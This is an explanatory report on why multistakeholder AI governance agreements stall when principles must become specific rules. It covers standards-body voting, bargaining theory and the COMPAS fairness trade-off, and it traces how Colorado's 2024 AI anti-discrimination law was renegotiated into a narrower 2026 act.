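# Why multistakeholder AI agreements break down over operational details

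## What is a multistakeholder AI agreement, and what does making it specific involve?

A multistakeholder AI agreement is a set of rules, standards or promises about artificial intelligence that governments, companies, civil society groups or independent experts draft together or advise on. Some are one-page statements issued at the end of a summit, while others are treaties. Most consist of principles, meaning general aims such as fairness or human control that leave open who must do what. Far fewer contain operational specifics, the text that sets scope, duties, thresholds, deadlines, evidence, cost and enforcement. Negotiators have often agreed on principles and then disagreed over specifics, but not always. Several groups have produced detailed text, and some of it is binding, meaning that a statute, treaty or contract makes it legally enforceable.

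### Who takes part, and who decides

Most of these texts come from six kinds of process. In the loosest, a government or legislature appoints an advisory workgroup of company staff, academics, advocates and officials, and remains free to ignore its advice. Two Colorado groups of this kind took up the same state AI law, with opposite results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, also used this kind of group to develop its 2019 AI principles. Governments nominated the experts, as did, to a lesser extent, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), the group wrote an input document, which intergovernmental committees then reworked and adopted.

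Standards bodies write technical documents that companies can follow and auditors can check. The two main international bodies, ISO and IEC, have national standards institutes as members. In their joint AI committee, 60 countries have one vote each, according to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025). National members appoint the experts who draft the standards, but the joint procedural rules require those experts to act in a personal capacity (ISO/IEC, 2026). The European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have national bodies from 34 countries as members, with industry associations and other partner organisations as observers (CEN-CENELEC, *European Standards*). The EU can ask them for a harmonised standard, and once it has cited that standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies.

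At a treaty conference, states negotiate and other participants observe. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up its Framework Convention on AI with 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries. Industry, academics and civil society took part as observers, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Natorski reports that the states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

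Executives and researchers attend summits alongside ministers, but only governments and the EU sign the final declarations. Companies sign their own pledges, without governments. At Seoul in 2024, a group of Korean and global technology companies made a voluntary pledge, while leaders and ministers issued two declarations.

The last type, the co-regulatory code, is partway between a law and a pledge. A statute states a duty in general terms, and a code drafted with the affected companies and others specifies how to meet it. The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). Its provisions on such models are the most detailed that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in their sample for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The code binds only the companies that sign it.

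Natorski concludes that "multistakeholder" usually describes the early, consultative stage, and that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation. The evidence comes from public documents, attendance at UN and military-AI meetings, and some anonymous interviews. It all concerns intergovernmental forums and largely leaves out standards committees.

### How a group settles that it has agreed

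The rule for reaching a decision often matters more than who attends. Under a consensus rule, which UN talks on autonomous weapons use, a text passes only if no participant formally objects. The rule protects small parties from large coalitions, but it also gives every party a veto. Resnick (2014) described this drawback for engineers in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, writing that full consensus lets "a single intransigent person who simply keeps saying 'No!'" stop the work.

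The IETF, the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses rough consensus instead, with no vote and no veto. A chair collects objections, asks for the reasons behind them and judges whether the group has dealt with each one. Resnick imagines a group choosing between two protocols. An objector says protocol Y is cleaner. Others agree, but answer that they already have working code similar to protocol X and that an untested design is the bigger risk. If the chair finds that the group considered the objection and knowingly accepted the tradeoff, work goes ahead, though the objector can appeal. The number of people on each side doesn't decide the outcome, so a proposal with a hundred people for it and five against might fall short of rough consensus, while one with five for and a hundred against might reach it.

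All this depends heavily on the chair's judgement, and Resnick wrote partly because working groups were going back to counting supporters. It also suits engineering, where someone can usually test whether an objection is sound, but no test can establish whether a fine should be 2% or 6% of revenue.

Formal standards bodies combine majority voting with a search for consensus. An ISO/IEC committee's leadership first judges whether "sustained opposition" remains from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. National bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The quarter limit is harder to meet. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds test, but only ten members may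 vote no, so the draft needs 30. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

European standards bodies weight national votes, and Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* gives the threshold as 71% of the weighted total. For standards that the EU has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* has staff count the votes of all members and then, separately, those of a subset called "Blue-type" members. If the two results differ, the Blue-type result decides.

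In a fourth method, an appointed chair or host drafts the text, takes comments and redrafts it. According to Natorski, the Dutch government prepared and negotiated the closing text of a 2023 summit on military AI before the delegates met in The Hague, and South Korea drafted the text for the next summit after consulting other governments. The EU had independent chairs write its general-purpose AI code. Specific wording is more likely to survive under this method because no participant can delete a sentence alone. However, whoever appoints the chair gains influence, and a party that dislikes the result can still refuse to sign it.

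### Three scales for rating an agreement

Political scientists have a vocabulary for comparing the texts that come out of all this. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rated international agreements on three scales:

- Obligation is the degree to which the parties accept a commitment as law, so that a breach has legal consequences. Verbs such as "endeavour" and escape clauses lower it.
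- Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. At the bottom of the scale nobody can tell whether a party has complied.
- Delegation is how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it delegated almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. The US Sherman Act forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". That phrase is vague, but the law works because courts have built up precedent on what it covers.

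Few AI agreements have a court to interpret them. Abbott and colleagues observe that in this situation, the actors a vague norm should govern are usually the ones who interpret it. For example, each company would decide for itself what a fairness principle requires.

Making an agreement more precise does not necessarily make it stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while an exact limit of 55 would not slow them down. The added detail can also be an exception or a loophole.

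Four AI instruments, rated roughly on these definitions, come out like this:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Low | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | High, for states that ratify | Low | Low |
| ISO/IEC technical standard | Low | High | Low |
| EU AI Act, testing duty for models with systemic risk | High | Moderate | High |

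The UNESCO text has political weight but no legal force, and it addresses governments rather than companies, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The convention is a treaty, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. It enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU's AI Act rates high on delegation because a regulator, the European AI Office, can supervise and fine the companies.

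A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the negotiators failed. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that governments, companies and activists often prefer softer arrangements. K4DD gives two practical reasons for AI: non-binding texts are quicker to adopt, and they attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty.

### How far the principles had converged

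By 2019, written ethics guidelines for AI already overlapped a good deal. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of them, 88% published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Eleven principles recurred, though none appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

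Those counts show only how many documents mention a principle, and mentioning one commits nobody to much. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to, and how to carry it out. On fairness, some guidelines called for less bias in data, and others called for a right to challenge a decision or obtain redress. Companies wrote about discrimination noticeably less than about fairness or bias. Data protection offices favoured audits. The sample was also lopsided. The United States and Britain supplied over a third of the documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

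Seven years later, governments have moved from ethics codes to policy instruments, and a similar gap has appeared in those instruments. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had acted in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and the great majority named a kind of test without stating a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure.

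### Turning "AI should not discriminate" into a rule

Hardly anyone at a summit would oppose the sentence "AI should not discriminate". But a drafter who has to apply it to software that ranks job applicants must make at least eight decisions, each of which will disadvantage someone.

The drafter must first say which systems the rule covers. Covering every automated tool benefits applicants but also means the seller of a simple scoring spreadsheet has to comply. If the rule covers only machine learning, vendors of borderline products have a reason to describe them as something else. The drafter must then say how much software must contribute to a decision before the rule applies. If the rule applies only when software decides alone, an employer can avoid it by having a manager click "approve" on each ranking. A rule that applies whenever software influences the outcome covers far more employers,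 including careful ones.

The parties also have to define the duty, which could be to achieve similar outcomes across groups, to take reasonable care, or just to tell applicants that software ranked them. Applicants benefit most from the outcome duty and least from the notice. The parties must then decide who bears the duty. Developers want it to fall on employers, who chose to use the tool, but employers object that they cannot see how it works. Practice elsewhere doesn't settle the question. Schwab and colleagues counted 43 testing provisions that apply to those who deploy AI systems and 40 that apply to those who provide them. Their figures concern general-purpose AI rather than discrimination law, so they show that drafters face this choice but not how drafters would make it for hiring software.

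Proving compliance requires a test, and a small difference in the test's threshold can decide whether a product passes. Suppose the software shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 39 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, so the product fails if the rule requires at least 80% and passes if it requires 75%. It also matters who runs the test, because vendors save money and avoid embarrassment if they can run it themselves. Of the 136 testing provisions in the twenty jurisdictions, 90 allow or require self-assessment, while 30 allow an independent third party.

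Exempting small employers spares them paperwork but leaves their applicants unprotected. Vendors benefit from an exemption for trade secrets, which can leave a rejected applicant with no evidence. An audit costs much the same whether a vendor has ten customers or ten thousand, so a large vendor can absorb a requirement that drives a small rival out of business, and may not lobby hard against it. If each employer must pay for its own audit, vendors save money, but employers together pay many times over for similar work.

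The remaining details are who enforces the rules and what the penalties are. Companies generally prefer a single regulator to lawsuits from individuals, while applicants tend to want the right to sue, particularly where the regulator is weak. Weak regulators are common. Five of the nine dedicated AI regulators that Schwab and colleagues identified have no enforcement powers. A flat $10,000 fine could hurt a start-up but would be trivial for a multinational, whereas a fine set as a percentage of revenue could hurt the multinational and be trivial for the start-up. A grace period to fix problems helps every company but does little for applicants the software has already rejected.

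These choices also affect one another. An industry group might accept broad coverage if the penalty is small, but oppose it if individuals can sue. So a workgroup cannot easily settle them one at a time.

### Five forms of breakdown

Few breakdowns are stalls, in which the participants produce no text, or none that anyone adopts. Chile's AI bill, for example, has been before the legislature since 2024, and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that academia, business and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings.

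In a deferral, the participants postpone the hard decision. When an ISO/IEC committee cannot resolve the technical issues in time, for example, it may publish a Technical Specification, which is a lesser document, "pending agreement" on a full standard. In a dilution, the participants still address the subject but weaken the duty. Abbott and colleagues describe how European governments, facing a British veto under a unanimity rule, adopted their social charter as a softer instrument without Britain.

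Narrowing means keeping a duty but reducing what it covers. For example, the Council of Europe's AI convention lets a state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Exit means that a party refuses to accept an agreement. Natorski notes that more than 60 countries endorsed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

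## Why does agreement on a principle not carry over to its details?

One explanation, from legal theory, is that the parties never fully agreed. A vague word let each of them sign for its own reasons, and drafting the details exposed the difference. Another, from the study of international bargaining, is that the parties may understand one another perfectly well but think the terms are worth a long fight because the rule will last and be enforced.

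### Agreeing for different reasons

People who disagree about fundamental questions still run courts and governments together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described how lawyers agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without settling the deeper principle. Two judges might both rule that a city cannot ban a particular march, one because she values free speech for its own sake, the other because he distrusts officials who pick which marches to allow. Sunstein argued that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

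Parties to agreements on AI principles usually settle on the abstraction and leave the particulars open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the same pattern in constitutions. Agreement on phrases such as "equality under the law" makes it possible to write a constitution, while agreement on particular doctrines and practices keeps the law working afterwards. A constitution can leave "equality" open because courts will decide, case by case, what it requires. Most AI principles have no court to interpret them, so the parties don't confront their disagreement until somebody has to draft the details.

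In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) defended incompletely theorized agreements as a method for AI policy. They addressed a split between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with much more capable future systems. They proposed setting the dispute aside where it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps could support norms that make researchers more careful about publishing work that is open to misuse, one because criminals might exploit the work and the other because it fears the open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who maintained a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals, won over officials, and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

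An agreement of this kind has to be about a specific policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. If the parties agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they end up in what Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", where the agreement discourages open argument about principles without helping anyone act. Even a concrete agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out which future cases it covers. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

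Stix and Maas support their proposal with short historical sketches and did not test it on an AI negotiation. The two camps they discuss both want responsible AI policy and differ mainly in why. A software vendor and a rejected job applicant are further apart, because a rule that helps the applicant may cost the vendor money. The method therefore seems better suited to building a coalition than to settling terms between opponents.

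Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, was much less hopeful about principles. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested concepts, which people can sincerely and reasonably interpret in ways that lead to different requirements. The conflict appears only when someone tries to put the principle into practice. Mittelstadt also argues that wide agreement on a principle does not justify any particular rule derived from it. Each step, from principle to norm to technical requirement, involves a new choice that needs its own justification.

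Doctors do work from broad principles, and AI guidelines closely resemble the classic four of medical ethics. But medicine, Mittelstadt argues, has four supports that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.
- The profession has a long record of working out what good conduct means. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and is now highly detailed, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new rules on research.
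- Ethics committees, professional boards and similar bodies have had practice in turning principles into everyday decisions.
- Patients can sue for malpractice, and a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise.

Hospitals and drug companies also need money, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation limits how far they can put it ahead of patients. He also cites evidence that codes do little by themselves. In one study, the ethics code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. In a meta-analysis covering many professions, codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Mittelstadt observes that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code that nobody can enforce, and can improve its reputation immediately.

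Mittelstadt wrote before the EU passed its AI Act, so his fourth point is weaker in Europe than it was, but a statute must still be translated into practice. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, condensed parts of the Act into 14 requirements and took them to the developers at a small AI startup. The developers found that some requirements matched what they already did or wanted to do, but they regarded those aimed at outside verification as box-ticking. The study covered a single company with no products in the Act's high-risk category, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. Still, the study suggests that people can read the same legal text as useful engineering or as paperwork, depending on whom they think it helps.

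### When a principle has to be measured

Some disagreements would survive any amount of goodwill and discussion, because two reasonable measures of the same principle cannot both be satisfied.

 

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for one kind of fairness, using COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Both descriptions of the data were accurate. The following identity explains how that can happen:

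FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend. Northpointe's test was whether this is equal across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk. ProPublica compared both error rates.

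The identity follows from counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk, given a PPV of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
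| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as their counterparts in group B, even though the tool passes Northpointe's test exactly. A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but only by raising that group's false negative rate to 0.8, so that the tool would miss four in five reoffenders in group A compared with one in five in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

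Neither condition held in the data Chouldechova used on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but the error rates also differed considerably at the higher cutoff they preferred.

These differences matter once a rating has consequences. If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders would serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B. A summit declaration can say that risk scores must be fair without specifying a measure, but whoever drafts the compliance test has to decide which measure the tool may fail. That choice can also vary by sector. According to Chouldechova, equal selection rates, the measure behind the hiring example in the previous section, suit employment but are hard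 to justify for predicting reoffending.

The proof applies only to principles that have competing numerical measures. There is no mathematical obstacle to a company and a regulator agreeing on what a transparency report should contain. If they can't agree, it is probably because one of them would have to pay for the report or reveal a secret.

### Deals worth fighting over

Political scientists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to keep dealing with one another, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first choose which agreement to enforce. There are nearly always several versions that every state prefers to no deal, but the states rank them differently. Expecting a long future together makes the chosen version easier to enforce, but it also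 makes each side's preferred version more valuable to it, which gives each side a reason to hold out.

Suppose two parties must choose between two deals. One pays the first party 6 per round and the second party 4, and the other reverses the payments. Both get nothing until they agree. A payment of 1 in the next round is worth d today, where d is between 0 and 1. A party that concedes now receives 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − d) in total. If it waits one round and the other party then concedes, it receives 6 in every later round, worth 6d/(1 − d). Holding out is therefore worth more than conceding if d exceeds 2/3. For an impatient party with d at 0.5, conceding is worth 8 and holding out is worth 6. With d at 0.9, conceding is worth 40 and holding out is worth 54.

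This calculation assumes that the other side is certain to concede after one round. The other side can do the same sum, of course, and if both hold out, both go without. In Fearon's model each party knows only the odds that the other will give in at any moment. If neither concedes at the very start, the expected delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are a party's shares of the total gains under its better and worse deals, r is the rate at which both parties discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. In the example above, x is 0.6 and y is 0.4. If each side loses 0.1 a year and discounts the future by 10% a year, the expected delay is two years. If the discount rate is 5% instead, the expected delay is four years. If the discount rate stays at 10% but each side loses 0.6 a year, the expected delay is one year. A standoff is never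 certain, and in one of Fearon's examples the parties settle within a year about 63% of the time.

The same reasoning explains some vague texts. If nobody could monitor or enforce any version of a deal, the parties have no reason to bargain seriously over which version to choose. Fearon expects them to discuss how enforcement might become possible, to make vague commitments for political purposes, or not to negotiate at all. By this logic, a government can sign a statement that AI should be safe with little risk, because nobody will hold it to a definition. Serious opposition should appear when wording might acquire legal force, which some participants have feared could happen in the internet standards work on AI usage preferences (signals that tell AI companies how they may use a website's content).

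Fearon's evidence comes from trade and arms control. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site weapons inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy. With no way to verify a deal, neither side negotiated very seriously, and the US secretary of state was more interested in winning over public opinion. Reconnaissance satellites largely solved the monitoring problem in the 1960s. The two governments then argued over which missiles to count, and over how many defensive systems each could have and where. Negotiators in the global trade rounds of the period also got stuck over who would make the next concession, and seldom over fear of cheating. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round came in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority expired.

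These cases fit the model but are far from a test of it. Fearon could not measure how much governments discounted the future, and he notes that complexity, technical disagreement and domestic politics also slow talks down. Selection is also a problem, because parties bargain seriously mainly where they think enforcement is possible. A study of only serious negotiations will therefore underestimate how often fear of cheating prevents such negotiations.

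The model also allows only two deals, whereas a fine or a testing threshold can take almost any value. Bargaining theory generally predicts that parties will settle at once if they know each other's position and can propose any compromise. If they don't know each other's position, a party may still delay to prove that it can live without a deal. Holding out can be riskier when there are more parties, because the others may go ahead alone. When Britain held up talks on the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty on the common market, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area. A consensus rule prevents the others from going ahead alone inside the forum, but they can still leave and sign an agreement elsewhere.

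So far this section has treated each party as a single actor with one set of preferences, but few governments or companies are. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and also with ministries, parties and interest groups at home. Russian diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, work to instructions from Moscow. Putnam notes that these domestic groups must ratify an agreement, formally or informally. A general principle rarely upsets any of them, but a specific duty makes clear who will bear the burden. Domestic divisions can also help an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1% of national output, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new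 efforts to reach 7% growth. Nearly all of the package took effect. Putnam attributes this to a powerful minority inside each government that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding and used the summit to get it past opponents. Other factors also contributed, but the case shows that summit promises can be specific and that governments sometimes keep them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

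Many vague AI texts fit both accounts. Most of the testing provisions in the twenty jurisdictions described earlier are non-binding and have no threshold. The drafters may have disagreed about what an adequate test is, or may have seen no point in arguing over a threshold that nobody would enforce.

A change in legal status would be more informative. Suppose a committee agrees on detailed guidance, and a legislature then proposes to make the same words compulsory. If members who accepted the guidance now object, hidden disagreement about meaning is a poor explanation, because the meaning hasn't changed. Fearon's argument predicts this reaction. If the committee can't agree on the details even as voluntary guidance, with little money or legal exposure at stake, vague wording looks like a stronger explanation.

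Time limits should matter only on Fearon's account. The parties have less at stake in a rule that expires after two years than in a permanent one, so they should settle on it sooner. An expiry date wouldn't reconcile two readings of "fairness", though people might tolerate a reading they think is wrong for a while. Making it more harmful to go without a deal should also shorten a standoff over terms, but it wouldn't change what anyone thinks the principle means.

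If the main problem is instead vague wording, disputes should arise even between participants with the same interests, such as two civil rights groups that discover they favour different error rates. Working through actual cases should then help, as Sunstein's lawyers found, because people may accept the same outcome for different reasons. Where interests conflict, worked cases could make the dispute worse by showing each side more precisely what it stands to lose.

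Technical standards are hard to explain with a theory based on enforcement alone, because ISO/IEC standards are voluntary and yet committees write them in great detail. Fearon allows for a few agreements that more or less enforce themselves, such as air traffic guidelines. Standards that make products work together are similar, since a company that ignores them mainly hurts itself. A company has much less reason to comply voluntarily with a standard for testing bias, so Fearon's argument implies that committees will struggle more with bias tests than with file formats, especially when a law will rely on the standard.

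## Why did one Colorado group fail and another agree on the same law?

In 2024 Colorado turned the principle that AI should not discriminate into a binding statute, and companies and consumer groups spent the next two years arguing over its terms. A public task force could not settle the hardest disputes. A private working group, which included some of the same business groups, agreed unanimously on a replacement in March 2026, largely by giving up the original law's central duty.

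That law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) sets out its main terms. Developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, had a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to adopt a risk management policy, assess a system's impact before using it, and notify the people it would affect. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked the legislature to revisit it before its February 2026 effective date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

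### Six public meetings

A 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had the job of proposing changes. Four members were legislators, including Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, who chaired the task force. The others included academics, the heads of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association, and advocates from Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

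According to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It spent the first meeting on procedure and the next four mainly on presentations from companies, advocates and officials, and set aside only the last for discussing recommendations. It posted its presentations, meeting summaries and draft recommendations online.

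The two sides wanted to move the law in opposite directions. Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) describes a December 2024 hearing where technology groups asked for easier compliance, while consumer advocates asked for more civil rights protections, more transparency, fewer exemptions and a right for individuals to sue. A compromise halfway between them might have looked much like the existing law.

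In February 2025 the task force sorted the proposed changes into four categories:

- A handful of minor changes seemed to have everyone's support. The report gives no examples.
- On other points, agreement looked achievable with more time. These included which decisions count as "consequential", which systems to exempt, and when a deployer must carry out an impact assessment.
- Some changes would probably need a wider deal covering several sections. For instance, nobody would need to define a "substantial modification" of a system if impact assessments fell due at fixed intervals.
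- On the remaining issues the task force found "firm disagreement" and made no substantive recommendation.

It gave seven examples of firm disagreement: the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the exemption for small businesses, whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before enforcement, trade secrets, the right to appeal, and the scope of the Attorney General's rulemaking together with the law's start date.

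Most of these concern who bears a cost or a risk rather than what discrimination means. The definition of "algorithmic discrimination" was also in dispute, but the task force listed it among the changes that needed a wider deal. Members thought agreement on it might depend on what duties developers and deployers would have and how the state would enforce them. That fits the bargaining explanation in the previous section better than the idea that a vague word had hidden a disagreement.

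When the task force failed to agree, it recommended that talks continue. Its report was still useful because it identified which issues negotiators would have to trade against one another.

### Two more attempts in 2025

Rodriguez then introduced a bill to amend the law but dropped it when few participants backed it, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Polis called a special session of the legislature in August 2025. Two competing bills failed, mainly over liability.

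One proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which means a claimant could collect the full damages from either. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 80% at fault and the software vendor 20%. The applicant could collect all $100,000 from the vendor, which would then have to recover $80,000 from the employer. If each company owed only its own share, the vendor would pay $20,000 and the applicant would lose whatever the employer couldn't pay.

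Unable to agree, legislators moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026.

### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis appointed a new group, which met in private. It included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. TSS Colorado reports that business was often on one side of the talks, with civil rights and labour groups on the other.

Consumer Finance Monitor lists legislators among the participants. But Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law and vice chair of the task force, said in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law* that none took part, "by design because of open meeting laws". Titone is probably right, because when the proposal came out, Rodriguez said he looked forward to reading it, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

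Polis announced on 17 March 2026 that the group had agreed unanimously on a framework for a new law, but some members still expected changes to the text. Titone said many of the "yes" votes came with caveats, and the Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to move the framework forward based on "targeted revisions".

The bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on 1 May with Rodriguez as a lead sponsor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

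### What happened to the seven disputes

The table compares the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) with press accounts of the framework, mainly from TSS Colorado and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

| Issue disputed in 2025 | Framework, March 2026 | Act, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" test for which systems the law covers | Covers automated technology used for consequential decisions | "Materially influence" test: the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome |
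| Duty of care | Transparency notices in place of audits; fault depends on each party's role | No duty of care; existing anti-discrimination law applies, and courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
| Exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Press accounts mention none | None |
| Chance to fix a violation before enforcement | 90 days | 60 days, if the Attorney General thinks a fix is possible; not required for knowing or repeated violations; ends on 1 January 2030 |
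| Trade secrets | Press accounts mention no terms | Companies may withhold them but must disclose that they have withheld something |
| Right to appeal | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Same limit; the reviewer needs training and power to override, and must not default to the software's output |
| Attorney General's rulemaking, and timing | Rules due by the end of 2026 | Rules on disclosures and consumer rights due by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect; other rules optional |

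The largest change is the removal of the duty of care, along with the impact assessments and risk management policies. Deployers' main duties are now to give notice that they use such software, explain its role within 30 days of a decision against someone, and offer that person a human review and a way to correct wrong data. The Act applies existing discrimination law to these decisions but does not require anyone to check a system for bias before using it.

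Dropping those duties probably made the small business exemption less important. The exemption had spared small deployers only some of the law's requirements, and the new law requires less of everyone. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirms that the Act applies to organisations of any size. A small employer has therefore lost its exemption but has lighter duties than a large employer had under the 2024 law.

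Business lost on some points. The definition of covered technology is now broader and can include simple scoring tools as well as machine learning. The drafters had also cut the grace period from 90 days to 60 by the time they introduced the bill. The legislature's summary of the introduced version mentions no expiry date for this grace period, so legislators probably added the 2030 date during the two weeks of debate. On Fearon's account of bargaining, an expiry date should make a disputed rule easier to accept.

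The Act also departs from the framework on contracts. TSS Colorado reported that the framework left contract terms between developers and deployers enforceable. The Act generally voids clauses that require one company to cover another's liability for that other company's own discrimination. Without that provision, a large vendor could have used its standard contract to shift its share of the liability to a small employer.

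The group's other members also got favorable terms. Most of the Act does not apply to hospitals covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions, and schools can use their existing student-record procedures to comply.

### What consumer groups gave up

In December 2024, consumer advocates asked for a right to sue and fewer exemptions. The Act creates no new right to sue, and only the Attorney General can enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Violations can carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to Arnold & Porter, but a staff that small will probably pursue few cases.

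The clearest public praise for the deal came from business. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and sat on both the task force and the working group, told TSS Colorado she was particularly happy with the liability terms and the bar on new private lawsuits. TSS Colorado, StateScoop and KUNC quote none of the consumer members who voted yes, so those members' reasons are harder to determine.

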